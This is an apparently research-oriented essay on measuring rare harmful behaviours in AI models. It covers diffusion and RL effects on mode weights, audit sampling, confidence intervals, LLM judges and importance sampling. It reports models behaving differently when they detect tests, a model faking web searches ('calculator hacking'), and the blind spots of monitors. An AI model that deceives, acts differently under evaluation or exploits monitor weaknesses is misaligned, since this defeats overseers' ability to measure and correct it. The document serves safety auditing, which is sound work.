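| Guarantee | Model rate if the true rate is 20% | Model rate if the true rate is 0.001% |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation at most 0.01 | 19% to 21% | 0 to 1.0% |
| KL divergence at most 0.01 | 15% to 26% | practically 0 to 1.0% |
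| KL divergence at most 0.0001 | 19.4% to 20.6% | 0.00000002% to 0.014% |
| KL divergence at most 0.000001 | 19.9% to 20.1% | 0.0006% to 0.0015% |

Theorists have proved that diffusion models with accurate scores come close to the data distribution in total variation. A total variation distance of 1% would be an excellent result for an image generator, but it would still allow the model to produce the rare behaviour a thousand times too often or never. Dennehy and colleagues caution that closeness in total variation may not be enough to recover features of a distribution that depend on its low-probability regions.

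Reaching a useful total variation would also take an enormous amount of data. Wu and Cai (2026), in *Diffusion Models Are Statistically Optimal for Learning Low-Dimensional Multi-Modal Distributions*, cite results showing that, for densities with $d$ coordinates and smoothness $\beta$, the number of training examples needed for a total variation of $\delta$ grows as $\delta^{-(2+d/\beta)}$, leaving out logarithmic factors. To guarantee that the model's rate of fraud is at least half the true rate, $\delta$ must be $5\times10^{-6}$. Even for extremely smooth densities, where the exponent is close to 2, that means about 40 billion examples, before any constant factor. Estimating the rate of fraud directly would take far fewer examples, since 1.6 million would contain about 16 fraudulent letters, enough for a standard error of 25%.

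Dennehy and colleagues conclude from their theorem on Gaussian mixtures that a model with a well-trained score gives the correct weights even when these are extreme. In the theorem, the loss is at least a constant times the squared error in the weight. For modes 9 apart with equal weights, the constant was 0.0056. With the same modes and noise schedule, a true weight of $10^{-5}$ and model weights of at least $10^{-5}$, the formula gives $k=23.0$. The exponential factor $e^{-(k^2+k)/4}$ is then about $10^{-60}$, and the constant is about $10^{-58}$. (These values are calculated here from the formula, which the paper does not evaluate for such a weight.) The theorem would rule out a model weight of $10^{-4}$ only if the loss were below $10^{-66}$.

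This figure mostly reflects how loose the proof is. The paper's plots put the true sensitivity index at 0.37 or more, and with that value a loss below $3\times10^{-9}$ would be enough. Even this requirement is stricter than necessary, because the index is a minimum over all wrong weights, and large errors set that minimum. The identity between the KL divergence and the sum of Fisher divergences shows that the tenfold error raises the paper's loss by between 1 and 2 × 10⁻⁵. Developers still wouldn't notice the increase, because the constant in the denoising loss is thousands of times larger.

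### How few rare examples the training data contain

Finite data would limit the accuracy of the model's rate even if training were perfect. Among $n$ examples drawn independently from a source in which the behaviour has rate $\varepsilon$, the expected number of cases is $n\varepsilon$, with a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{n\varepsilon}$. If a model reproduces its training set's proportions exactly, its rate therefore has a typical relative error of about $1/\sqrt{n\varepsilon}$ compared with $\varepsilon$.

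| Training examples | Expected cases at a rate of 1 in 100,000 | Typical relative error |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 million | 10 | 32% |
| 10 million | 100 | 10% |
| 1 billion | 10,000 | 1% |

If a behaviour occurs in one of every 100,000 examples in a large source, a training set of 100,000 examples drawn from it has a 37% chance of containing no cases. The data rate has no such sampling error, because it is counted over the training set itself. But if a developer estimates it from one sample of the source and trains on another, the two samples may contain quite different numbers of cases. Copies make this worse, since a hundred letters based on one fraudster's template give much less information about fraud in general than a hundred unrelated letters.

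The model also has to learn what the rare letters look like. Wu and Cai analyse data that lie on $M$ flat subspaces, one for each mode, using a score estimator designed for the proof rather than a neural network. They show that the average squared error of the score within a mode falls in inverse proportion to the number of training examples from that mode. Among a million examples, a mode with weight $10^{-5}$ has about ten, so the limit on its error is roughly 100,000 times the limit for a mode with nearly all the data. The overall loss weights this error by the mode's probability, and the two factors cancel. A rare mode that the model has learned badly may therefore add no more to the loss than a common mode it has learned well.

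Wu and Cai's main theorems assume that each of the $M$ modes holds at least $1/(cM)$ of the probability, where $c$ is a constant. With only two modes, a weight of $10^{-5}$ requires $c=50{,}000$, and the constants in the theorems may depend on $c$. One could instead treat fraud as one of 100,000 equally common kinds of letter, but the upper bound on the score error is proportional to $M^3/n$, where $n$ is the number of training examples, and $M^3$ would then be $10^{15}$. The proof gives numbers of examples that are sufficient, and far fewer may be enough in practice. Wu and Cai's simulation used 50,000 examples for 128 modes, about 390 per mode, and measured the score error but did not check the mode weights.

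Their guarantee for the generated samples bounds the Wasserstein distance, which is also an additive measure. If the two kinds of letter are 10 units apart, making fraud ten times too common moves 0.00009 of the probability by 10 units, a distance of 0.0009. Reaching that accuracy for data with ten intrinsic dimensions requires on the order of $10^{30}$ examples.

### Language models that predict the next token

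Unlike the Fisher divergence, which can barely change when mode weights are wrong, the next-token training loss does penalise wrong rates. The penalty is small for rare behaviours, though. If a behaviour's true rate is 1 in 100,000 texts and the model produces it ten times as often, the loss rises by only $6.7\times10^{-5}$ nats per text.

In a language model, the probabilities of the first few tokens that distinguish a mode from the others determine its weight. If fraudulent letters always began with the same unusual greeting, the probability of that greeting would determine the model rate, and the tokens after it would have no effect. A letter may contribute 500 terms to the loss, but only a few of them carry information about how common that kind of letter is.

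### What text diffusion models learn from

Text diffusion models start from a corrupted text and restore many tokens at once. Some are now commercial products. *Inception's Mercury 3* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a model released in October writes more than 1,000 tokens a second, and Inception's *Diffusion at Scale* describes it as more than 40 times larger than the company's first. The losses used to train text diffusion models respond to mode weights, even though diffusion models for images grew out of score matching, which is insensitive to them.

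The most common form of corruption replaces tokens with a mask. Kuleshov (2026), in *How to Build a Diffusion Language Model*, takes simple masked diffusion as the starting point for explaining recent open models. Training picks a masking probability $t$ between 0 and 1, masks each token with that probability to get $x_t$, and asks the network for the missing tokens. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) gives the standard bound, which with the sign reversed is the loss

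$$\mathcal L_\theta(x)=\mathbb{E}_{t,\,x_t}\Big[\frac1t\sum_{i\ \text{masked}}-\log p_\theta(x^i\mid x_t)\Big]\ \ge\ -\log q_\theta(x).$$

Next-token training minimises the average of the right-hand side over the data. A small enough excess in the masked loss therefore guarantees a small KL divergence.

Strings of 100 digits show where the mode weights enter. Suppose that 20% of the strings are all zeros and 80% are all ones, and that the model has these weights reversed. A single visible digit reveals all the others, so the mistake matters only when every digit is masked. This happens with probability $t^{100}$, and the network then gets each of the 100 digits wrong by 0.83 nats on average. The total is

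$$\int_0^1\frac1t\cdot t^{100}\cdot100\cdot0.83\,dt=0.83,$$

exactly the KL divergence. Pseudolikelihood, which predicts each digit from the other 99, would miss the error completely. But only about 1 training draw in 101 masks the whole string, so all the information about the weights comes from that small share of the draws. For weights of $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-4}$, the same integral gives $6.7\times10^{-5}$.

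*Understanding and Accelerating the Training of Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) proves a more general version. At each level of masking, the loss equals an unavoidable uncertainty plus the average KL divergence between the true and predicted probabilities of the missing tokens, so it reaches its minimum only when the predicted probabilities match the true ones. Generation starts from fully masked text, as *On the Trainability of Masked Diffusion Language Models via Blockwise Locality* (2026) describes, so the heavily masked levels matter most for the model rate.

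Another approach learns ratios between the probabilities of texts that differ in one token. These ratios form the concrete score, the discrete counterpart of the score. In 2024, Aaron Lou and colleagues introduced score entropy, a loss for learning them. On clean text the ratios hardly depend on the mode weights, for the same reason as in the Poisson mixtures of Matsubara and colleagues. Corruption brings texts from different modes closer together, and the loss covers every level of corruption. *Multi-Mask Diffusion Language Models for Few-Step Generation* (2026) derives its training loss from the concrete score and proves that this loss is an upper bound on the KL divergence of the generated text.

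Google DeepMind's *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026) describes an open model that corrupts text by replacing tokens with random ones from the vocabulary rather than with masks. The network learns the probability of each original token given the corrupted text. When all the tokens being generated are random, only the prompt and any earlier text carry information about the original tokens, so the correct probabilities depend directly on the mode weights.

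Some models add Gaussian noise to numerical representations of the tokens. Discrete methods had largely replaced this approach, but Dieleman (2026), in *Continuous diffusion language models*, sees it making a comeback. The earlier findings about noise levels and mode weights apply to these models too, as long as training includes noise levels at which the different kinds of text overlap.

Small errors are harder to measure in a masked model than in a next-token model. A next-token model can compute the likelihood of a text in one pass, but *Dual-objective Language Models* (2025) found that an accurate estimate for a masked model takes at least 256 levels of masking. The *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* notes that Mercury and Gemini Diffusion are available only through proprietary interfaces, so outsiders may not be able to compute their loss at all.

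The sampler can also change the rate of a rare mode. In the earlier example of strings of digits, if only 1 string in 100,000 is all zeros, a sampler that fills in one digit at a time produces such strings at the right rate. A sampler that first fills in two digits at once draws them independently, so both are zero only once in 10 billion times, and they disagree once in 50,000 times. The DiffusionGemma report acknowledges that simultaneous draws can conflict. Its remedies include a sampler that uses entropy, a measure of how uncertain each token is, with a recommended threshold of 0.1. But a choice with probabilities of 0.00001 and 0.99999 has an entropy of only 0.000125 nats, so a rule of this kind would treat it as settled.

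The recommended temperature, which falls from 0.8 to 0.4 during generation, also affects the rare rate. If a single choice at temperature 0.8 decides between the two modes, a probability of $10^{-5}$ becomes $10^{-5/0.8}$, or about 1 in 1.8 million.

### How reinforcement learning changes the weights

The reinforcement learning that usually follows pre-training changes the mode weights on purpose. A common objective is to maximise the average reward $R(x)$ while staying close to the original model $\pi_0$:

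$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi}[R(x)]-\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0),\qquad\text{with solution}\quad\pi^*(x)\propto\pi_0(x)\,e^{R(x)/\tau}.$$

The number $\tau$ sets how strongly the penalty limits changes to the model. If every fraudulent letter earns a reward of $R_1$ and every other letter earns $R_0$, the odds of fraud change by a factor of $e^{(R_1-R_0)/\tau}$. The table shows the result for $\tau=0.1$ and an original rate of 1 in 100,000.

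| Reward for fraud compared with other letters | Change in the odds | New rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 lower | ÷ 22,000 | 1 in 2.2 billion |
| 0.2 lower | ÷ 7.4 | 1 in 740,000 |
| 0.2 higher | × 7.4 | 1 in 13,500 |
| 0.5 higher | × 148 | 1 in 675 |

Fraudulent letters might earn a higher reward if, for example, the people or models rating them favour persuasive writing and don't recognise the fraud. A modest difference in reward then affects the model's rate of fraudulent letters far more than any plausible error in pre-training. The rate in the data no longer predicts the model's rate unless someone also knows the rewards for the rare behaviour, which are hard to know because raters seldom see that behaviour.

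Training may end far from the ideal solution $\pi^*$. Maximising the objective minimises $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$, which averages over the model's own outputs instead of over data. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Importance Weighted Score Matching for Diffusion Samplers with Enhanced Mode Coverage* that this reverse KL divergence encourages a model to concentrate on some modes and miss smaller ones. They study samplers for known densities, but the arithmetic is the same for a language model. If $\pi^*$ gives fraud a weight of $10^{-5}$, a model that never writes a fraudulent letter but otherwise matches $\pi^*$ has a reverse KL divergence of about $10^{-5}$ nats. In next-token training, the same omission would make the KL divergence infinite.

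Reinforcement learning also provides little direct evidence about rare behaviour, because the model learns from its own outputs. At the original rate, a training run with a million letters would include about ten fraudulent ones. The rate may change mostly as a side effect of what the model learns from the other letters. For instance, rewarding honesty might make fraud rarer, while rewarding persuasive sales letters might make it more common.

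Text diffusion also complicates reinforcement learning, because many methods need the probability of a whole output. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* points out that masked models cannot provide it exactly, so developers use the bound instead. The bound works well in practice, but it could distort the relative weights of two kinds of text if it were looser for one than for the other.

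DiffusionGemma shows how many training stages can separate the original data from the final model. Its developers started from the weights of Gemma 4, a next-token model that had already been through post-training. They trained it to restore corrupted text, then combined reinforcement learning with a procedure that teaches the model to generate in fewer steps. An auditor who measured the rate of fraud before and after this last stage could not tell from those two figures how much of the change came from the rewards and how much from the faster sampler.

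## Which frequency an audit sample measures, and how precisely

Because reinforcement learning and the sampler both change the mode weights, the training data say little about how often a finished model writes fraudulent letters. An auditor can avoid the problem by counting the model's own outputs. Suppose the auditor draws $N$ prompts from the distribution $D$, generates one output for each with sampler $S$, and sets $X_i=1$ if output $i$ is harmful (a failure) and $X_i=0$ if it is not. Then

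$$\mathbb{E}[X_i]=\mathbb{E}_{c\sim D}\big[P_S(x\in H\mid c)\big]=r(D,S),$$

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N X_i\Big]=r(D,S).$$

The share of failures in the sample is therefore an unbiased estimate of the model rate, whatever loss the model was trained with. If score matching has made fraudulent letters ten times too common, the share estimates the inflated rate, which is correct because the model does write them that often.

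### Where blindness can enter an audit

The two lines above assume that the auditor counts real outputs, on prompts from the right distribution, with the right sampler. Wrong mode weights can bias the result when one of these assumptions fails:

- The auditor doesn't count at all, and uses the data rate in place of the model rate. With score matching on clean data, a low loss gives almost no reason to expect the two to agree.
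- A generator trained by score matching supplies the test prompts, or simulates the environment in which the model acts. The generator's mode weights then decide how often each kind of situation comes up in the audit.
- A Markov chain looks for failures by making small random changes to one starting prompt. Like Langevin sampling, it can stay near its starting mode for a very long time, so the failures it finds may all be of one kind.
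- The auditor uses learned log-densities to reweight outputs, as importance sampling requires. A diffusion model's density at zero noise can have the wrong mode weights even when its samples have the right ones.
- The audit runs the model with a different sampler from the deployed one.

An ordinary chat model learns by next-token prediction, so its auditor will mostly encounter score matching's insensitivity to mode weights in the auditing tools. For example, the auditor might use a diffusion model to generate images to show the chat model.

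### A generator with the wrong mix of prompts

Suppose that real users send two kinds of prompt. Group A makes up 99% of the traffic, and the model fails on one in a million of these prompts. Group B makes up the other 1%, and the model fails on one in a thousand. The deployment rate is

$$0.99\times10^{-6}+0.01\times10^{-3}\approx1.1\times10^{-5}.$$

Group B accounts for 91% of failures, so a percentage error in its weight causes almost the same percentage error in the total failure rate. The table shows what an auditor would measure if a generator produced perfectly realistic prompts of both kinds but in the wrong proportions.

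| Weight the generator gives to group B | Measured failures per million | Compared with the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 (correct) | 11.0 | – |
| 0.1 | 100.9 | 9.2 times too high |
| 0.001 | 2.0 | 5.5 times too low |

A larger sample narrows the interval but doesn't correct the estimate. With the weight at 0.1, ten million generated prompts would produce about 1,000 failures and a 95% interval of roughly 95 to 107 per million, far above the true rate of 11 per million. If the generator learned by score matching on clean data, the error in the weight would hardly show in its training loss either.

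An auditor who can tell the groups apart can still use the generator. A small Fisher divergence is good evidence that the prompts within each group are realistic, so the auditor can measure each group's failure rate separately and take the group weights from another source, such as real traffic. About 100 of 10,000 real prompts would belong to group B, enough to estimate its weight with a relative standard error of about 10%. This method doesn't work for a group that nobody has thought to define.

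### Replaying real conversations

In June 2026 OpenAI published *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, which describes a method that takes its prompt weights directly from users. The team draws users' messages at random from recent ChatGPT traffic, after automatic removal of identifying details, and keeps each conversation up to that message. The model awaiting release writes the next reply, and a judge, another language model with fixed instructions, labels the reply for each kind of misbehaviour. The share of replies with a given label is the forecast for that behaviour. After release, the team runs the same judge on real traffic to check the forecast.

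Replaying conversations gives every kind of prompt, including kinds that nobody has named, roughly the weight it has among real users. But the weights come from the previous model's users, and the sample covers only some of them. The team left out business customers, developers using the API, conversations with attached files, and anyone who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. The method also simulates only one reply, so it misses failures that develop as a user responds to the new model.

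Prompts from real conversations also make a test harder for a model to detect, which matters because a model may behave better when it detects one. When GPT-5.2 was asked to sort conversations into real use and tests, it labelled as tests 5.4% of real ChatGPT conversations, 5.1% of simulated ones, and at least 98.9% of those from each group of conventional evaluations.

The main trial covered 20 kinds of misbehaviour by GPT-5.4, from hateful content to lying about tool use. The team registered its first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. It then made the simulation more realistic and registered its final forecasts on 20 April, after the release but before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes.

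OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the median forecast across several GPT-5 models was wrong by a factor of 1.5. If the true rate is 10 in 100,000, that means a forecast of 15 or 6.7. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 in 100,000 replies and the measured rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast.

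Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with two simpler methods. One used OpenAI's existing set of difficult prompts, which were chosen because earlier models failed on them, so the set's prompt weights are wrong by design. For behaviours whose rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5 from one model to the next, the simulation predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases and the difficult prompts in 7. The other method assumed that nothing would change, and it was a much stronger baseline. The simulation did better for 11 of the 20 behaviours in GPT-5.4, but its average score was slightly worse. Its advantage was in the behaviours whose rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5, where it did better in 8 of 11 cases.

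To find the source of the errors, the team also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. This removed any error due to the choice of prompts, leaving only chance and differences between the simulation and the real product. These accounted for most of the error in the worst forecasts. With a perfect simulation, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The team suspects that the main cause was a difference between its sampling pipeline and the product's, which it has since fixed. The prompt weights thus probably contributed less to OpenAI's largest errors than this difference did.

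The deployment rate also changes over time. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a typical behaviour varied more from week to week under one model than between successive models, although updates to the models' instructions may explain part of this. They suggest using the most recent conversations available. Forecasts can also be hard to validate. In the system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI acknowledged that it could not fairly check its forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had since changed the simulation.

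Outside auditors have no access to ChatGPT's traffic, so the team tried the same procedure on WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. The users agreed to have their conversations published in return for free access to older OpenAI models. With 100,000 of these conversations, the average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's recent data. Sheahan and Carroll (2026) extended the test to five models in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* and found that 95% of the predictions were within a factor of about 11.

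They also found the errors were about 37 times larger for six behaviours connected with agentic work, in which a model uses tools over many steps. WildChat contains very little work of that kind. In this respect, WildChat resembles the generator that gave group B a weight of 0.001, except that the shortage in WildChat reflects how people used chatbots in 2023.

OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure behaviours that occur less often than once in 200,000 messages. The team had about 200,000 conversations from each model before GPT-5.4. A behaviour at that limit would still be absent from 37% of samples of 200,000. One that occurs once in ten million conversations would have a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of a million.

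### How many failures an estimate needs

These limits follow from the binomial distribution of the number of failures $K$ among $N$ independent outputs. If the model's failure rate is $p$, the expected number of failures is $Np$, and the relative standard error of the estimated rate is about $1/\sqrt{Np}$, the same formula as for rare training examples.

An auditor needs to observe about 100 failures to estimate their rate with a relative standard error of 10%. If one output in 100,000 is a failure, that takes about ten million outputs. A sample of 400,000 would contain about four failures, which gives a relative standard error of about 50%.

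The usual 95% interval, $\hat p\pm1.96\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/N}$, treats the count as normally distributed and works badly when there are few failures. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested it on simulated benchmarks. With 100 questions, the 95% interval contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. If a model never fails, the interval has zero width, which wrongly suggests certainty. They recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval,

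$$\frac{K+\tfrac12z^2\pm z\sqrt{K(1-K/N)+\tfrac14z^2}}{N+z^2},\qquad z=1.96.$$

Their warning is about benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred questions. For rare behaviours it also applies to much larger samples, because a million outputs may contain only three failures. The table gives 95% intervals for the failure rate per million, based on a sample of a million outputs. The Clopper–Pearson interval in the last column uses exact binomial probabilities and is constructed to contain the true rate in at least 95% of samples.

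| Failures in a million outputs | Usual interval | Wilson | Clopper–Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 0 | 0 to 3.8 | 0 to 3.7 |
| 3 | −0.4 to 6.4 | 1.0 to 8.8 | 0.6 to 8.8 |
| 10 | 3.8 to 16.2 | 5.4 to 18.4 | 4.8 to 18.4 |
| 100 | 80 to 120 | 82 to 122 | 81 to 122 |

Bowyer and colleagues consider the Clopper–Pearson interval too wide for general use. But for rare failures, its upper limit hardly differs from the Wilson interval's, and the upper limit is usually the one an auditor cares about.

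An auditor who finds no failures usually wants only an upper limit. The chance of seeing none is $(1-p)^N$, and setting this equal to 0.05 gives

$$p=1-0.05^{1/N}\approx\frac{-\ln0.05}{N}\approx\frac3N.$$

After 100,000 outputs without a failure, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 3 in 100,000. Sheahan and Carroll give the same figure for their WildChat sample. The auditor would need three million outputs without a failure to show that the rate is below one in a million, and one failure among them would raise the upper limit to 1.6 in a million.

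OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff before the model's release in September, and had an automated monitor grade the severity of any misbehaviour from 0 to 4. The monitor found no cases of severity 4, the grade for actions that form part of a broader misaligned plan. By the $3/N$ rule, the rate on such tasks could still be as high as 1 in 18,000. The monitor flagged 34 tasks at severity 3, compared with 73 for the previous model, a reduction of 53%. Treating the two counts as independent gives a 95% interval of about 30% to 69% for the reduction. The data therefore support the claim that the new model did better on these tasks, but the size of the improvement is uncertain.

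The replay was also less realistic than the ChatGPT simulations. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of the tasks, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from a mixture of models. If that awareness changed its behaviour, an interval based on the count would not account for the resulting error.

Chance also affects how auditors judge forecasts. Suppose a behaviour occurs in 1 in 100,000 replies both in a simulation and in real use, and each sample contains 200,000, so the expected count in each is two. Williams and colleagues add half a failure to every count to avoid dividing by zero. With that adjustment, the two measured rates will still differ by a factor of two or more about 44% of the time. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 therefore plots the errors of its simulation against the range that chance alone would produce.

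Finding a behaviour nobody has defined takes more occurrences than measuring a known one, because a single odd reply is easy to overlook. Williams and colleagues assumed that their search of real traffic would notice any new kind of misbehaviour that appeared at least ten times. They allowed for up to ten new kinds and wanted at most a 5% chance of missing any of them. With about 700,000 conversations, the lowest rate that met these requirements was 2.86 in 100,000, or 20 expected cases. If the search finds nothing new, that is much weaker evidence against behaviours rarer than this.

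### Many outputs from few prompts

All these formulas assume independent outputs. Auditors often generate many outputs from each prompt, because good prompts are scarce and outputs are cheap. The estimate is still unbiased if the prompts are a random sample from $D$, but it can be much less precise. With $n$ prompts and $m$ outputs for each, the variance is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat p)=\frac{r(1-r)}{nm}\big[1+(m-1)\rho\big],\qquad\rho=\frac{\mathrm{Var}_{c\sim D}(p_c)}{r(1-r)},$$

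where $r$ is the model rate and $p_c$ is the probability of failure on prompt $c$. The number $\rho$ is 0 if every prompt has the same probability of failure, and 1 if some prompts always cause a failure and the rest never do.

The table compares two models that both fail at a rate of 1.1 in 100,000. One is the model with prompt groups A and B, for which $\rho$ is about 0.0009. The other always fails on 1.1 of every 100,000 prompts and never on the rest. The auditor generates a million outputs in each case, and the last two columns show how many independent outputs would give the same precision.

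| Prompts | Outputs per prompt | Groups A and B | Some prompts always fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 100,000 | 10 | 992,000 | 100,000 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 527,000 | 1,000 |

Sampling the same prompts repeatedly, instead of adding new ones, loses little precision when failures are improbable even on the worst prompts. If the failures come from a few prompts that reliably cause them, repetition adds nothing, and a test with 1,000 prompts would probably include none of those prompts. The auditor usually doesn't know which case applies, so after a test without failures, the safe upper limit on the failure frequency is three divided by the number of prompts, however many outputs were sampled for each.

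When a test does produce failures, the auditor can use the data to estimate the loss of precision. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends standard errors that account for groups of related questions, such as several questions about one passage of text. On real benchmarks these were up to three times as large as ordinary standard errors, and a threefold increase is equivalent to having a ninth as much data. Bowyer and colleagues found that intervals based on this correction were still too narrow in small samples. The correction also gives a standard error of zero when there are no failures, so it can't replace the rule above.

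The same caution applies to several messages from one conversation, or several conversations with one user. If one persistent user causes half of a week's failures, a sample of that week's traffic may be a poor guide to the next week's failure rate.

### When the judge makes mistakes

Nobody can read ten million outputs, so auditors rely on a language model to find the failures. The share of outputs that the judge flags is not the model rate. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) gives the relation between them. If $p$ is the true rate, $s$ is the share of failures that the judge catches (its recall) and $f$ is the share of harmless outputs that it wrongly flags, then the expected share of flags is

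$$p_{\text{flag}}=s\,p+f\,(1-p).$$

Suppose the true rate is 1 in 100,000 and the judge is right 99.9% of the time, catching every failure but wrongly flagging 0.1% of harmless outputs. Among a million outputs it will flag about 1,010, of which ten are failures. About 99% of the flags are false, and the flagged share is 101 times the true rate.

In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) describe the problem of false alarms at Pinterest, where a language model labels daily samples of what users see. They calculate that with a true violation rate of 0.1% and the same rate of false alarms, about half of the flags are false. For rare violations, false alarms distort the estimate more than missed cases do, because missing 10% of violations lowers the estimate by only 10%. Pinterest therefore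 writes the model's instructions to minimise false alarms while keeping recall acceptable.

Solving the equation for $p$ gives a standard correction from epidemiology, the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

$$\hat p=\frac{p_{\text{flag}}-f}{s-f}.$$

Dobi and colleagues apply the correction when the false-alarm rate exceeds about a tenth of the measured rate. When the true rate is 1 in 100,000, the correction is unreliable because it subtracts two nearly equal numbers. If the false-alarm rate is really 0.1%, an auditor who believes it is 0.095% gets a corrected estimate six times too high, and one who believes it is 0.105% gets a negative estimate. The auditor would need about 40 million reliably labelled harmless outputs to estimate the false-alarm rate precisely enough for a standard error of 50% in the final result.

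Having people check the flagged outputs is much easier. In the example, they would read 1,010 outputs instead of a million and find the ten real failures, and the judge's false alarms would no longer matter. Reviewers will still disagree about borderline cases. Specialists who checked false alarms at Pinterest found that few were plainly harmless. Most were close to the policy's threshold, so a small change in the definition of a failure could change the rate considerably.

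OpenAI tests its forecasts by comparing the judge's labels before release with the same judge's labels afterwards, so a good forecast doesn't show that the rates themselves are right. Shared false alarms can make a forecast look better than it is. If the predicted true rate is 1 in 100,000, the actual rate is 10 in 100,000, and the judge adds 10 false alarms per 100,000 to both, the reported rates are 11 and 20 per 100,000, and a tenfold error appears to be a 1.8-fold error.

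People who check only the flags will not find the failures that the judge missed. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined judges of AI agents that carry out transactions over several turns of conversation. Recall was so low that a flag rate of 10% implied a true rate between 29% and 56%. In one batch the judge flagged nothing, so no correction could recover the true rate. If the recall $s$ is known, the upper limit on the true rate after zero flags becomes $3/(sN)$, so a judge that catches one failure in five raises the limit from $3/N$ to $15/N$. OpenAI's monitor has reported severity 4 only by mistake or in artificial tests, so its recall on real severity-4 cases is unknown.

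Recall is hard to measure for rare behaviours. If the judge catches 80% of failures that occur once in 100,000 outputs, a million unflagged outputs contain about two that it missed, and finding them would mean reading nearly all of the million. The practical alternative is to test the judge on known failures, collected from earlier incidents or written for the purpose. This may overestimate recall, since known failures are probably easier to recognise.

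The final interval should also include the uncertainty in the recall. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) derives intervals that account for error from both the test sample and the labelled examples used to assess the judge. Suppose the judge catches 40 of 50 known failures, and people confirm ten of its flags in a million outputs. The best estimate is then 12.5 failures per million. But the recall could plausibly be anywhere from 67% to 89%, and the count of ten is uncertain by nearly a factor of two in each direction. Combining the extremes of both gives a cautious range of about 6 to 27 per million.

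## Estimating rates too low to count

If a behaviour occurs once in a hundred million outputs, an auditor who wants to see ten cases has to generate and judge about a billion outputs. Researchers have developed three kinds of shortcut. Importance sampling draws outputs from a modified model that fails more often, then weights each output to correct for the change. Splitting breaks the rare event into a sequence of more likely ones. Tail extrapolation measures how the probability of failure varies among a few hundred prompts and extends the trend to a much larger number of prompts. All three can save a lot of computation, but they can also give a precise-looking estimate that leaves out most of the failures.

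Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, gave the problem a formal statement. Take a distribution $D$ of inputs, a model $M$, and a property $C$ that equals 1 for unwanted outputs and 0 for all others. The task is to estimate

$$\Pr_{c\sim D}\big[C(M(c))=1\big]$$

when random sampling would almost never produce a case. They ran their models at temperature 0, where the same prompt always gives the same output, so all the chance lies in the prompts. Chat models usually draw their outputs at random too. Their model rate is an average over prompts, $r=\mathbb{E}_{c\sim D}[r_c]$, where $r_c$ is the probability of failure on prompt $c$. Some of the methods below estimate $r_c$ for one prompt, others search over prompts, and an auditor may need both.

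### Importance sampling

Write $p(x\mid c)$ for the probability that the audited model answers prompt $c$ with output $x$, and $q(x\mid c)$ for the same probability under the proposal. Let $h(x)$ be 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. Multiplying and dividing by $q$ gives

$$r_c=\sum_x q(x\mid c)\,\frac{p(x\mid c)}{q(x\mid c)}\,h(x)\;\approx\;\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^k\frac{p(x_i\mid c)}{q(x_i\mid c)}\,h(x_i),\qquad x_i\sim q.$$

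Suppose a model answers a certain prompt with a fraudulent letter 1 time in 100,000, and the proposal distribution makes every such letter 10,000 times likelier. About 100 of 1,000 draws are then fraudulent, each with an importance weight of 1/10,000, and the estimate is $100\times0.0001/1{,}000=0.00001$. Its relative standard error is about 9.5%. Direct sampling would need about 11 million outputs to match that precision.

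Real savings are smaller because the importance weights vary. The weight of a text is a product of one ratio per token, so small differences accumulate. If the logarithm of each ratio varied independently with a standard deviation of only 0.1, 1,000 letters of 500 tokens would give about as much precision as 7 letters with equal weights. The ideal proposal would produce only failures, in the same proportions as the audited model does. Every weight would then equal $r_c$, and a single draw would give the exact answer, but nobody can build this proposal without knowing how to sample the failures.

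Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, applied the method to harmful answers from chat models. To measure how often such answers occur, they first sent 313 harmful requests to five models, without trying to get around the safety training, and had a judge model grade the answers.

| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, asked once at temperature 0 | Requests with at least one in 10,000 answers at temperature 1 |
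|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

A test that asks each question once can therefore miss most of the requests that a model sometimes answers harmfully. But the last column is very sensitive to mistakes by the judge. If the judge wrongly flagged 1 in 10,000 harmless answers, 63% of requests would have at least one flag even if the model never answered harmfully.

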